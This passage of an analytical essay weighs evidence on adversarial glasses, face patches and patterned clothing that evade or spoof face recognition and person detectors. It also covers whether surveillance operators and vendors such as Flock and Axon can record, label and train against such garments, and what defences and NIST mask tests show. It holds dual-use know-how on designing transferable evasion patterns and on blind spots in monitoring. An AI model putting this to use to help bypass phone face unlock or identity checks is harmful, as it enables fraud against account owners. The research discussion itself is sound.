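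The experiments on unseen models have been small. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), one volunteer wore printed eyeglasses designed to make the wearer match three other people. The researchers filmed the volunteer from the front, measured the similarity to each target in 100 randomly chosen video frames, and concluded that the eyeglasses still transferred well after printing. But 100 video frames of one person facing a camera are nearly the same observation repeated, and a higher similarity doesn't show whether the volunteer would have passed at a threshold used in practice.

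*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a later experiment with more people. The researchers optimized a patch using queries to ArcFace, a public face model, and then tested it on FaceNet. Ten people took part under varied lighting, and the researchers measured the share of video frames in which the software misidentified them. In their digital tests, an attack succeeded if the similarity between two pictures of one person fell below the model's threshold. This is dodging, the goal of someone on a watchlist. But the researchers chose both models, which are well known in research, and could look up or set their thresholds.

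Results from different teams are hard to compare because each team films different faces in different light. To make comparisons fairer, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company RealAI simulated faces in three dimensions, so that every patch could be tested in the same poses and lighting. They describe the method in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), and report that patches designed with the simulator worked better on both known and unseen models, in simulation and on real faces. The simulator doesn't give an attacker access to a vendor's model.

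Wang, Liu and colleagues, who proposed glasses fitted with infrared lasers, write that earlier worn attacks often look suspicious, work poorly when the surroundings change or have limited success in practice. Their criticism is believable because the published tests use few people and favourable conditions, although they have a reason to stress the faults of methods that compete with their own.

### The phones that RealAI unlocked

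RealAI also made the most widely repeated claim about worn patterns. The claim dates back at least to *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021), a second-hand account of the company's test published on 28 January 2021. RealAI computed a pattern from a photograph of the phones' registered user and put it on a pair of glasses. A tester wearing the glasses unlocked 19 Android phones within 15 minutes. The phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. A twentieth phone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. RealAI also reported passing the face checks of some government and financial apps and opening a bank account in the owner's name.

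RealAI chose the phones, and the tester held each one at arm's length and looked into it. The goal was to pass verification as someone else, which is almost the opposite of a pedestrian trying to avoid a watchlist match. Kang doesn't name a surrogate model or give the number of testers or attempts. BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a condensed repost that is weak evidence on its own, adds that RealAI had registered the same face on all 20 phones.

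If one unchanged pair of glasses unlocked all 19 phones, that would be strong evidence of transfer, because RealAI is unlikely to have had the weights of every brand's software. Kang does not make clear whether the team changed the pattern between phones. The testers could also see whether each attempt unlocked the phone, which gave them decision-only query access if they wanted it. And the 19 phones came from five brands, so they may contain far fewer than 19 different face models.

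The accounts also mention no comparison with a plain photograph. The pattern covered the eye region and came from a picture of the owner, so an ordinary print of the owner's eyes on the same frame might have opened some of the phones too. Speight, in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, reports that the British consumer organisation Which? can still bypass camera-based face unlock on many new phones from major brands, except iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few high-end Android models. Aadeetya (2026), in *Face ID on these Android phones carry a major security risk*, describes a similar report, apparently about photographs held up to the phone. This weakness doesn't explain away RealAI's result, because a photograph of a whole face is not the same as a stranger wearing printed glasses, but it makes an unlocked phone poor evidence that a computed pattern, in particular,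 carried over.

More careful systems add a separate anti-spoofing model, which checks whether the camera is looking at a real, live face. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) reports that attacks that work on a face recognition model alone are much less practical against systems with this check, because it catches many of them. At a lock, a person who fails the check is kept out. On a street, the check could help the evader, because software that discards a suspicious face never compares it with the watchlist. That would change if the operator had the software flag those faces to staff.

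### Hiding the face from the detector

If the face detector misses a face, the software has nothing to compare with the gallery. Evading the detector is therefore similar to evading person detection, with one score and one threshold.

*Got My "Invisibility" Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive real-world test of this approach described here, with 17 participants. The team designed black-and-white patches on three public face detectors and printed them for the wearer's cheeks. They worked from heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a detector's decision, rather than lowering the detectors' scores directly. They averaged the three detectors' maps and adjusted the patches until the average was spread evenly over the picture instead of concentrated on the face. The researchers reasoned that different detectors rely on the same parts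 of a face even if their internal calculations differ.

They then tried the patches on systems whose software they had not examined: the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, a photo-editing app, Alipay's face payment function, and a surveillance camera that also measures body temperature. They report that the patches consistently hid the wearer's face from these systems. Ten kinds of random patch on the same part of the face did not, so covering the cheeks can't alone explain the effect. Few studies of worn patterns include this control.

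The study's best-known result, a 97.5% success rate, comes from tests of 200 pictures at 60 centimetres on public research detectors that the researchers had not used to design the patches. For the phones, apps and surveillance camera, they show example pictures and describe the outcome as consistent, but give no success rate. These examples show that the patches can work on unseen commercial products, but the 97.5% figure applies only to the public detectors.

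Using more surrogates helped here too. At 60 centimetres, adding a second detector improved the success rate by 40% and a third by another 12%, a shrinking gain much as the averaging formula predicts. Ma and colleagues also beat two older attacks, but one appears to be earlier work by two of the same researchers, so the comparison is not independent.

Their videos show how quickly conditions matter. They filmed with one face detector at a confidence threshold they describe as typical of commercial systems.

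| Distance | Frames | Frames with the face detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm, with patches | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| 60 cm, with patches | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| 90 cm, with patches | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |
| 30 to 90 cm, no patches | 647 | 647 (100%) |

The detection rate rose tenfold between 30 and 90 centimetres but stayed low. Of six newer detectors that were also not used in designing the patches, three became steadily more confident about the patched face in good light as it moved away. The other three became less confident between 30 and 60 centimetres and more confident again at 90. Ma and colleagues suggest that distance blurs the patch, and that some detectors blur it further by shrinking the picture. Two of the six partly resisted the patches in good light but not in the dark.

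A street camera is several metres away and usually above head height, and Ma and colleagues warn that long distances could make the patches ineffective. In images from the Hikvision camera that Huang and colleagues used, a patch 5 centimetres wide spans about 56 pixels at 90 centimetres and 10 at 5 metres. The face shrinks at the same rate, and at 5 metres it is only about 30 pixels across, which is too few to identify people reliably. An operator who wants to recognize faces at that range needs a longer lens or a sharper sensor, and either would also make the patch clearer. Distance may therefore harm a pattern on the face less than these close-up trends suggest, but someone would have to test this from above, on people who aren't looking at the camera.

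The patches hid faces turned to the side more easily than faces turned towards the camera, because the detector is better at finding frontal faces even without a patch. People on a street rarely look straight into the lens, but operators tend to put face recognition cameras where people walk towards them.

The researchers appear to have made each patch from photographs of its wearer. A patch sold to thousands of people would have to work on faces it was not designed for, and the study's success rates don't cover that. The patches quickly lost their effect as they were made smaller, and the full-sized ones are obvious to anyone standing nearby. A version built into a medical mask was less conspicuous and had only a slightly lower success rate.

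Whether evasion works depends heavily on the sensor. In the test, the iPhone's camera app failed to detect the patched face, but its unlocking system, Face ID, still detected it because it projects infrared dots to measure the face's shape in three dimensions. A flat print hardly changes that shape. The iPhone 11, on which RealAI's glasses failed, also uses Face ID. Ma and colleagues add that such sensors are too expensive to be common, and an ordinary street camera records only a flat picture.

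### Faces compared with bodies

Attacks that impersonate someone else transfer less well than attacks that hide people from a person detector. Impersonation attacks built with one surrogate succeeded 0% to 6% of the time on unseen commercial services. Huang and colleagues' rendered coats hid people from an unseen Faster R-CNN in 4% to 30% of cases, and from unseen YOLO models far more often. Using several surrogates for impersonation narrowed the gap on one of three services.

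Judging by the rates alone, hiding the face from a detector transfers better than hiding the body. Ma and colleagues measured a rate of 97.5% on research detectors, while Huang and colleagues reached 87% between two models of the same YOLO family. Part of that gap must come from the test conditions, because Ma and colleagues' subjects stood within a metre of the camera and wore patches made for them, whereas Huang and colleagues simulated moving figures seen from above. The evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the gap would remain if both methods were tested with the same camera.

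Dodging is the goal that matters most to someone on a watchlist, but the commercial tests barely measure it. The geometry suggests that it should transfer much better than impersonation, since pushing the model's representation of the face in almost any direction will do. But a pair of glasses covers a small part of the face, and face models learn to ignore ordinary changes such as glasses and beards, so the push has to be strong. Dodging probably transfers about as well as evading an unfamiliar person detector, but this is closer to a guess than a finding because so few wearers have been tested on so few models.

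The evidence doesn't cover police systems. Wenger and colleagues list only cloud services and public detectors as real-world targets. Experiments since then have used cloud services, research models, phones, apps, a laptop and one temperature-screening camera. Police cameras differ from all of these in gallery, threshold and viewing angle, and they film people who are walking. Police forces could add patterned glasses to the trials they already run with their own staff and count how many alerts disappear.

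Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the real threat from the many published attacks is hard to assess. One reason is that researchers make different assumptions about the attacker. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues proposed describing every test by the kind of change the attacker makes, the attacker's goal and capability, and what the attacker knows about the target's training data and structure. Success rates can't be compared without those details.

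The choice of target can matter even more. In *SAP-DIFF*, patches made on public models fooled Face++ three times out of four but did badly against Aliyun, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of how well the attack works on commercial services. Face++ has been a popular target since 2016, and a team that wants to show that its attack works has good reason to keep choosing it.

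## What an operator records, notices and can label

Operators have the best records of the garments that fail to hide the wearer. A garment that works stops the software from detecting the wearer, and most of what the software saves, searches or shows to staff starts from a detection. This weakens the case for the operator's advantage, which assumes that operators see every garment evaders wear in front of their cameras and can train on the footage.

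### Five steps from the camera to the training set

Five things have to happen before a garment can improve a model, and any of them can fail.

| Step | What has to happen | How a garment drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The camera saves or sends a picture of the wearer | The camera sends only pictures in which something triggered it |
| Kept | The picture still exists when someone looks for it | The operator deletes footage on a schedule |
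| Noticed | A person or a program picks the wearer out | The software made no entry, so there is nothing to look up |
| Labelled | Someone marks where the wearer is and enters "person" | Reviewers see only pictures the software selected |
| Available for training | Whoever trains the model has the picture and may use it | The footage stays with an operator who can't change the model |

Ordinary closed-circuit television records continuously, so it captures every wearer. The Flock camera described earlier selects and crops frames before sending them. If it selects frames based on detections, it sends an image of a pedestrian it missed only when something else in the same frame triggers it.

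Storage limits have a similar effect. Axon sells body cameras and stores police video. Under its *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), the unlimited storage plan excludes continuous video from fixed cameras, though customers may save clips. Someone has to choose each clip, so an agency on that plan keeps footage of a missed wearer only if somebody noticed them or wanted the clip for another reason. Axon's customers must set a retention period from 30 days to 99 years. For plate readers, Flock (2026) gives a default of 30 days, which customers can change.

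Vendors find out about false detections more easily than about misses. Under Flock's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), the company flags false positives to improve its system and doesn't send low-confidence plate reads to users. A user who checks a false positive can see the mistake because the software recorded the detection, but nobody receives a record of a plate or person the software failed to find.

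Saving the boxes that fall below the threshold would narrow this gap with few extra resources. In the earlier example, the woman in the patterned coat scored 0.31 against a threshold of 0.40. If the software logged every box above 0.10, it would record her and the shop mannequin, which scored 0.35. It would still not record her if a pattern pushed her score below 0.10.

### How a missed person can still surface

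Few patterns hide a walking person all the time. The detector still found Huang and colleagues' filmed walkers about a third of the time, which would often be enough to start a track. A tracker predicts where a person will be in the next frame, and if the box disappears, it keeps looking for a while before ending the track. Tracks normally end at exits, so software can flag one that ends in the middle of an empty concourse as suspicious. Pillars, crowds and luggage trolleys also break tracks, so in a busy station most of these flags would have nothing to do with clothing. This method misses a wearer the detector never finds, because no track starts.

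A second camera can catch what the first one missed, because a pattern that works from most sides can still fail from behind, as it did in the same filmed tests. Where the views don't overlap, an operator can compare counts. If the ticket gates let 1,000 people through and the cameras beyond them found 990, the cameras missed about ten people, although the count doesn't show which ten. They can also compare two programs' results on one picture. If the face detector finds a face where the person detector finds no body, either the person detector has missed someone or the face detector has found a face on a poster.

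The operator can also run a slower and stronger detector over stored video, when speed no longer matters. Judging by the transfer tests on rendered figures, an operator who ran Faster R-CNN as a second check would find 70% to 96% of people wearing patterns made on YOLO models. But a pattern that transfers from the surrogate to the target may also transfer to the second detector, and then neither of the operator's models would find the wearer.

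The computing required is modest. If a city checks one frame per second from each of 100 cameras, it has 8.64 million frames a day. A model that processes 20 frames a second needs 120 hours for them, so five processors running around the clock would keep up. Reviewing the disagreements between the two models is harder. In the simulated night test described earlier, the detector missed many people who wore no pattern, so the additional people a better model found after dark would mostly be wearing ordinary coats.

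Adversarial patterns don't fool people, and a guard watching live video may well notice a loud one. But staff spend much of their time on the software's alerts, and the software raises no alert for a person it misses. Even a guard who notices the pattern can contribute a training example only if they know the software missed the wearer and write down the camera and time.

Investigations are probably the most reliable way for an operator to find people the system missed. For example, a shop reports a theft, and an officer watches the video, sees a man in a patterned coat at the shelf, and discovers that a search for people at that time returns nothing. The officer now knows that the system missed someone, and on which camera and when. Searching a police database with the stills may also give his name. This works only while the footage exists, and only for wearers who were near something worth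 investigating. Someone who wears the same coat to a peaceful march and goes home is unlikely to be found this way.

### What a flagging tool gives its reviewers

An operator could instead build a tool that looks for adversarial patterns in clothing and run it on every track. If $N$ is the number of tracks, $w$ the number of wearers among them, $s$ the tool's sensitivity (the share of wearers it flags) and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

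$$\text{flags}=s\,w+f\,(N-w)$$

On a day with 100,000 tracks and 10 wearers, a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of the wearers, and its false alarm rate determines how many other people it flags. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag.

| False alarm rate | Flags | Wearers among them | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 (47%) | 10 minutes |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9 (8%) | 55 minutes |
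| 1% | 1,009 | 9 (0.9%) | 8 hours 25 minutes |

A tool that flagged all ten wearers would find one more a day, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves a reviewer most of a working day. If only one wearer passes each day, the 0.1% tool still produces about 101 flags, and on one day in ten it misses the wearer.

The rates are assumptions, and the calculation also favors the operator by assuming that every wearer has a track. If the detector never finds five of the ten, the tool can examine only the other five, and it flags 4.5 of them on average, among about 104 flags in total. The five it can't examine wore the patterns that worked best. Running the tool on whole frames would include them, but the tool would then also have to reject every poster, shop window and patterned suitcase, which would produce many more false alarms.

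An hour of review a day is manageable for one large station. Across a hundred such stations, a city would need more than a dozen full-time reviewers to find about 900 wearers a day, if there were that many.

### Who may train on the footage

A city that finds and labels the wearers its detector missed usually can't retrain the model, because the vendor owns it. Under Flock's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), the company owns its algorithms and models, and customers may not reverse engineer them or build on them. Axon has similar restrictions and also bars customers from using its products to monitor those products' performance, except as the agreement authorizes. Read literally, this means a police force would need Axon's permission to measure how often the software misses people in patterned coats.

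The vendor can change the model but needs a right to use the footage. Data protection law in the EU and the UK distinguishes the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The operator is normally the controller and the vendor the processor. A vendor that trained its products on the footage for its own purposes would become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, British police can use data collected for law enforcement for other purposes only where the law authorizes it. It is debatable whether improving a commercial detector counts as another purpose. In the United States, the vendor's rights depend more on the contract, and contracts vary widely between vendors.

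Flock has the broadest rights of the three vendors compared here. Under its February 2026 terms, customers own their data, including images, audio and video, but grant Flock a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it to "support and improve" its products. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026) compares these terms with the December 2025 version, which let Flock train only on a small fraction of images, stripped of identifying information and stored separately. The new terms dropped those limits. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that Flock can keep using a city's data after the city ends its contract.

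Flock (2026) replied that the change gave it no new rights and that perpetual licences are standard in the software industry because improvements have to outlast any one customer's contract. An older Flock contract in the records of Everett, Washington, already allowed the company to train machine learning on customer data, with a perpetual right to use it, but only if the data was anonymized. The February licence has no such condition. Flock defended the licence mainly on questions of ownership and sale, and didn't explain why it removed the limits on training. Van Pelt runs a site critical of Flock and is not a lawyer, but the wording of the two versions supports the criticism on this point.

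Flock updated its terms again in August 2026. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), the company's own account of the changes, lists a ban on selling customer data, stronger confidentiality and clearer rules on deletion after a contract ends. It mentions no change to the use of data for training. Customers who negotiated a separate agreement keep the terms they signed, so two neighbouring cities with the same cameras may have given Flock different rights.

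According to its plate reader policy of November 2025, Flock uses less than 1% of images for machine learning, without metadata, although it has a legal right to all the footage. If Flock drew 1% of images at random and photographed ten wearers a day, once each, about three of those pictures would enter the training set in a month. Removing the metadata also removes the time and place, which someone would need to match a missed person with a broken track, a second camera or a reported theft.

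Axon's default is the opposite. Under its July 2026 agreement, the customer is the controller and Axon the processor, and Axon may use customers' video only to run, support and secure its services unless they agree otherwise in writing. In a contract that Santa Ana, California, approved in February 2026, Axon states that it does not train its models on customer content, and the contract provides separately for customers who choose to participate.

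Some customers do let Axon train on their footage. Axon (2026) describes training an object detector for its redaction software on customers' videos inside each customer's storage boundary. Axon keeps only the finished model, the bounding-box coordinates and the test results. This avoids much of the access problem, but the company would have no pictures of a garment to use for the next model or to compare with finds from another city. An older appendix, Axon (2021), enrolled customers in the basic tier of an improvement programme by default and let them withdraw. Axon's rights to an agency's footage may therefore depend on which documents the agency signed.

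Verkada, which sells cloud-connected security cameras, has a setting, off by default, that lets its engineers collect, store, view and annotate a customer's images and video for model training. The engineers take the footage from Verkada's cloud storage, not from the cameras, so a wearer whose picture never reached the cloud stays out of the training data even if the customer turned the setting on.

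### The workers who label Flock's footage

Permission to use footage is of little value until someone labels the footage. In late 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that Flock hired people through the freelancing site Upwork, some of them in the Philippines, to review and classify footage. The article relied on training material and an online panel tracking the annotators' work, which Flock had accidentally left exposed. The instructions covered images of people as well as vehicles in the United States.

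Other outlets repeated the story using 404 Media's material, so it remains a single investigation. It is good evidence that Flock pays people to label footage, because it drew on the company's own documents. The workers label pictures that train the software and don't replace it when police run a search, so Wilkins (2025) was wrong to suggest that a firm like Flock hardly needs AI if it has enough cheap workers.

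It matters to an evader whether the workers label whole frames or only crops around existing detections. Someone who labels whole frames will mark a pedestrian in a strange coat like any other, without knowing that the detector missed them. This would be the easiest way for a vendor to collect images of people its detector missed, because nobody has to notice the failure. Someone who receives only crops will never see that pedestrian. 404 Media's account doesn't settle which of the two Flock's workers receive.

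Vendors can also skip human labelling and use a model's own detections as labels, which is cheap and works tolerably for ordinary people. But it can make the model worse at detecting wearers. Training normally treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so a frame with a missed wearer trains the model to ignore the coat.

### What operators still lack

Operators have a great deal of video of ordinary people from their own cameras, which evaders lack. But operators have no record of which people wearing clothing meant to evade detection passed undetected. Police can create such a record for a trial by sending their own staff past the cameras, but if the staff wear everyday clothes, the trial measures only how often the system misses people dressed that way.

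An operator can estimate the total number of misses without such a list, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the main detector finds 900 people in an hour of video, a second model finds 950, and 880 of them are the same people. If the two models miss people independently, the true number is about $900\times950/880\approx972$. Together they found 970, so both missed about two people. But a pattern that transfers breaks the assumption of independence. Ten more people wearing a pattern that hides them from both models would change none of the three counts, and the estimate would still be about two misses.

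An operator who finds footage of an undetected person in a busy print can't be sure the print was the cause, since the lighting or a bag held in front of the body could also explain the miss. Nor can the operator tell from the footage which surrogate models the designer used or which step of the software the pattern was meant to disturb. A small patch shrinks to a few pixels at long range, so the footage may not even preserve the design. A vendor who wants to study a commercial pattern would learn more by buying the shirt it is printed on.

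Finally, operators may have few varied examples of any one garment. With 9 finds a day, a station would collect about 270 clips in a month, but if the same ten commuters pass each morning, the clips show only ten coats, in much the same light and from the same angle. At the other extreme, each clip could show a different design. noRecognition's crowdfunded garments each have a different pattern, so an operator might film a given garment only once.

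## What an operator gains by training on the garments it has collected

An operator finds few garments, and most of those at least partly failed. Suppose the vendor still receives a few dozen good pictures of people in patterned coats, with the right to train on them. The vendor can retrain the recognizer to detect people in such coats, or build a separate tool that detects the patterns. Either should work on the coats in the pictures. The evader's next coat will be different, so the value of the collection depends on how well the training carries over to new patterns and how much it reduces accuracy on everyone else.

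### Training on attacked pictures

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked examples with the correct labels so that it resists them. For a coat, the vendor shows the detector a picture of the wearer together with the box it should have drawn. In the most studied form, the software computes a new attack at every step of training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

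Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for the correct answer, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $L$ for the error. The inner maximum finds the change that increases the current model's error the most, so the model trains against an attacker who always has access to its latest version. This takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared defences on ImageNet. The best model trained this way classified 63.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, against 80.4% for an undefended one.

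Collected garments allow only an easier version:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is a picture containing the $i$-th garment and $\pi_i$ is the weight the vendor gives it. The garments stay the same while the model learns. The model therefore gives up less ordinary accuracy, but nothing in the formula protects it against a garment that isn't on the list.

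### Attacks the detector has learned and attacks it has not

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, measured how well training a detector against some attacks protects it against others. They fine-tuned copies of YOLOv3 on pictures altered by different attacks and tested every copy on all the attacks. The attacks change the whole digital picture, so none of them is a garment. The table gives mean average precision, and a higher score is better for the operator.

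| Attack in the training pictures | Ordinary pictures | The attack it learned | Hardest attack it hadn't learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | – | 8.3% |
| PhantomSponges (adds false boxes) | 74.1% | 73.0% | 27.3% |
| EBAD, strong (changes labels) | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| CAA, strong (changes labels) | 72.2% | 66.3% | 53.0% |
| OSFD (disrupts boxes and labels) | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
| Three quarters OSFD, one quarter strong EBAD | 73.0% | 68.9% and 64.8% | 67.4% |

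Every copy was nearly as accurate on the attack it was trained on as on ordinary pictures. Against other attacks, every copy beat the undefended model's 8.3%, but the copies trained on a single attack were still a quarter to two thirds less accurate than on ordinary pictures. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 2 to 7 points.

Of these attacks, PhantomSponges is the most like a patterned garment, because it applies one fixed change to every picture instead of computing a new one each time. Training on it made the detector withstand that change almost completely but helped least against the other attacks. A vendor with one clear photograph of a garment can paste its pattern onto thousands of stored images of pedestrians, but this result suggests that the detector would mostly learn to withstand that garment.

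Protection also carried over better from strong attacks to weak ones than the other way round. A copy trained on a faint version of EBAD scored 38.1% against CAA at full strength, while a copy trained on strong EBAD scored 66.8%. An operator that relies on footage mainly finds garments that didn't hide their wearers. If the same holds for clothing, training on these weak patterns prepares the detector least for strong ones. The analogy is loose, since a strong pattern can also fail because the wearer stood too far away or in shadow.

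The last row of the table is more encouraging, because training on a mixture of two quite different attacks protected the detector against every attack in the test. Although it hadn't been trained on CAA, it scored 69.6% against it, which is higher than the copy trained on CAA itself. Variety seems to matter more than the number of pictures, and a station with the same ten commuters lacks that variety.

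The share of attacked pictures also mattered. When Winter and colleagues cut it from 100% to 25% of the training set, the CAA-trained copy's score against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%, while its score on ordinary pictures rose by about 2 points. A vendor that added 270 clips to millions of normal frames could expect very little benefit from them. It would have to repeat the clips, or paste the patterns onto other pictures, until they made up a large part of the training data.

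Operators have plenty of footage of people in ordinary clothes. Fine-tuning on unaltered pictures of the same kind as the test pictures raised the score against faint EBAD attacks from 22.0% to 48.7%, but the score against OSFD rose only from 6.6% to 8.3%. A vendor that trains on its customers' normal video may therefore make its system more resistant to some weak attacks without ever noticing an evader.

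### Software that looks for the pattern

Adding a separate pattern detector does not change the recognizer. The pattern detector searches the picture for areas that look like an adversarial pattern and blanks them out or repairs them before the person detector runs, or it alerts staff. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences, most of this type. They computed 94 patches with 13 published methods, pasted them onto photographs of people and measured how well each of 11 detectors found those people with and without each defence. The table gives average precision for "person", averaged over the detectors, and the worst single result.

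| Defence | How it finds the pattern | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74% | – |
| SAC | Model trained to outline patches | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Ad-YOLO | Detector trained to find patches | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| LGS | Smooths areas where pixels change abruptly | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| PAD | Looks for areas that don't fit the scene or their surroundings | 76.12% | 40.99% |
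| NutNet | Generative model marks areas unlike ordinary pictures | 76.53% | 55.79% |

PAD needs no training, according to Winter and colleagues, yet it did as well as NAPGuard, the best of the tools trained to detect patches, and much better than SAC and Ad-YOLO. An operator who has never collected a garment can therefore get about as much from this kind of defence as one who has. But PAD is impractically slow, at about 30 seconds per picture. Checking one frame a second from each of 100 cameras would take 3,000 processors with PAD and eight with NutNet, which needs 71 milliseconds per picture.

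More examples do help the trained defences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these defences miss patterns designed to look like normal clothing because the training data contained too few such patterns, not because the patterns lack the harsh, fine-grained texture of older designs, as many researchers had thought. When they trained existing defences on their more varied collection, average precision rose by 15.09% on average, and they also report gains on attacks left out of training. But they computed all 94 patches from published methods and public detectors. They have released the collection, so a vendor can download it instead of waiting for someone to wear such a pattern past a camera.

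NAPGuard marked the patches most accurately, but NutNet restored the most detections despite being only average at marking patches. An operator should judge a tool by its false alarms if it wants to flag wearers to staff, but can tolerate one that blanks out the wrong part of a coat if it only wants the software to detect them. In the example pictures, some defences also mistake parts of the background for patches.

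For a physical test, the researchers printed 30 of the patches and photographed them at distances up to 9 metres, in five levels of light and from angles up to 90 degrees. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Face recognition cameras usually get this frontal view. The test had only 540 frames, so it gives little evidence about any single combination of distance, light and angle.

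All of these figures are for attackers who ignore the defence. When Zheng and colleagues optimized patches against the detector and the defence together, the patches substantially evaded most of the defences. Defences that use complex or randomized models, or that rely on properties all patches share, held up better.

### Preparing for public surrogates without any footage

An evader's surrogate is usually a public model, which the vendor can download too. Sitawarin and colleagues built their defence, PubDef, on this observation. They assume an attacker who can inspect every public model for the task but can't train their own or send the target many queries. This is close to the situation of a person who buys a pattern or makes one with free software and can't query the target.

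They describe the contest as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and a method for computing the attack, and the defender picks a model to deploy. Suppose there are only two public models, A and B, and the vendor trains one defended model against each. To use invented figures, each defended model classifies 95% of pictures correctly if the attacker used the public model it was trained against, and 50% if the attacker used the other. If the vendor always deployed the model trained against A, the attacker would switch to B and accuracy would be 50%. Choosing between the two defended models with equal probability gives an average accuracy of 72.5% whatever the attacker does, and no other way of choosing guarantees more.

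With four real public models, Sitawarin and colleagues calculated a value of 73.0% for the same game. They then trained a single defending model against all four at once, using the second formula above, and it scored 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% on the four attacks. The vendor doesn't have to guess which surrogate the evader will choose, because it can train one model against several.

Training on every public model would be slow and proved unnecessary. The researchers grouped public models by how they had been trained, for example normally or with some kind of adversarial training, and took one from each group. They computed the attacks for training with a single, simple method. For the test they combined 24 public models with 11 methods, making 264 attacks, and reported accuracy against the most effective one. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

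| Pictures | Undefended model, ordinary pictures | PubDef, ordinary pictures | PubDef, attacks it trained on | PubDef, best of 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 76.2% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 63.0% |

The undefended models had 0% accuracy against the best attack on all three collections. PubDef's accuracy on attacks it had never seen was within 2 percentage points of its accuracy on the attacks it was trained on for the small pictures, and within 8 for ImageNet. Training on all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy by about 1 point on attacked pictures and lowered it by about 1 point on ordinary ones.

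The linear case from the discussion of transfer offers an explanation. In that case, a pattern works on an unknown target only through the part $c$ that the target shares with the surrogates. If the vendor trains against patterns computed on public models, the target relies less on that shared part, leaving its private part, which the evader can't see. Averaging more public surrogates then stops helping, because it only isolates $c$ more cleanly. Sitawarin and colleagues found something similar. Attacks computed on four public models together did slightly worse than the best attack from a single model, leaving PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

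So an operator can easily prepare for an evader who uses popular surrogates. Ten of noRecognition's eleven models appear to be public, and a vendor could compute similar prints on those ten even if noRecognition keeps its strongest ones private. An evader could avoid this by training a private surrogate, for instance on street photographs they had labelled themselves, though that takes far more work than downloading YOLOv5. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined and well-funded attacker could get past PubDef this way.

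The evidence comes from image classifiers and from faint changes to every pixel. The study tested no garments, and the researchers say they didn't examine stronger or different kinds of change. The nearest evidence on garments is Zheng and colleagues' gain of 15.09%, which also came from attacks on public models. That is much smaller than the rise from 0% to 63% on ImageNet, though the two measures aren't comparable.

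### Face masks in 2020

The pandemic forced face recognition vendors to deal with a sudden change in what people wear, and NIST measured the result. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), published in July 2020, reported tests of 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The researchers drew masks digitally onto photographs of travellers entering the United States and compared each with the same person's unmasked application photograph, using a threshold that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000.

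The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people wearing a mask that reached nearly to the eyes and covered about 70% of the face. Some algorithms that failed on fewer than 1% of unmasked faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones.

In November the same team tested 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March, in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020). The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut theirs as much as tenfold. In one example from the team's October slides, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (2020), the rate fell from 43% before March to 5% in July. The next table gives the factor by which the median algorithm's failure rate rose when people put on a mask.

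| How far up the mask reaches | Submitted before mid-March 2020 | Submitted since |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Over the nose, as usual | 25 times | 20 times |
| Nearly to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

A tenfold improvement within a few months shows how fast a developer can react when every customer has the same problem. The typical developer improved much less, and the best result with the largest masks stayed at about 5%. NIST also didn't know which developers had trained on masks, so some of the improvement may be ordinary progress.

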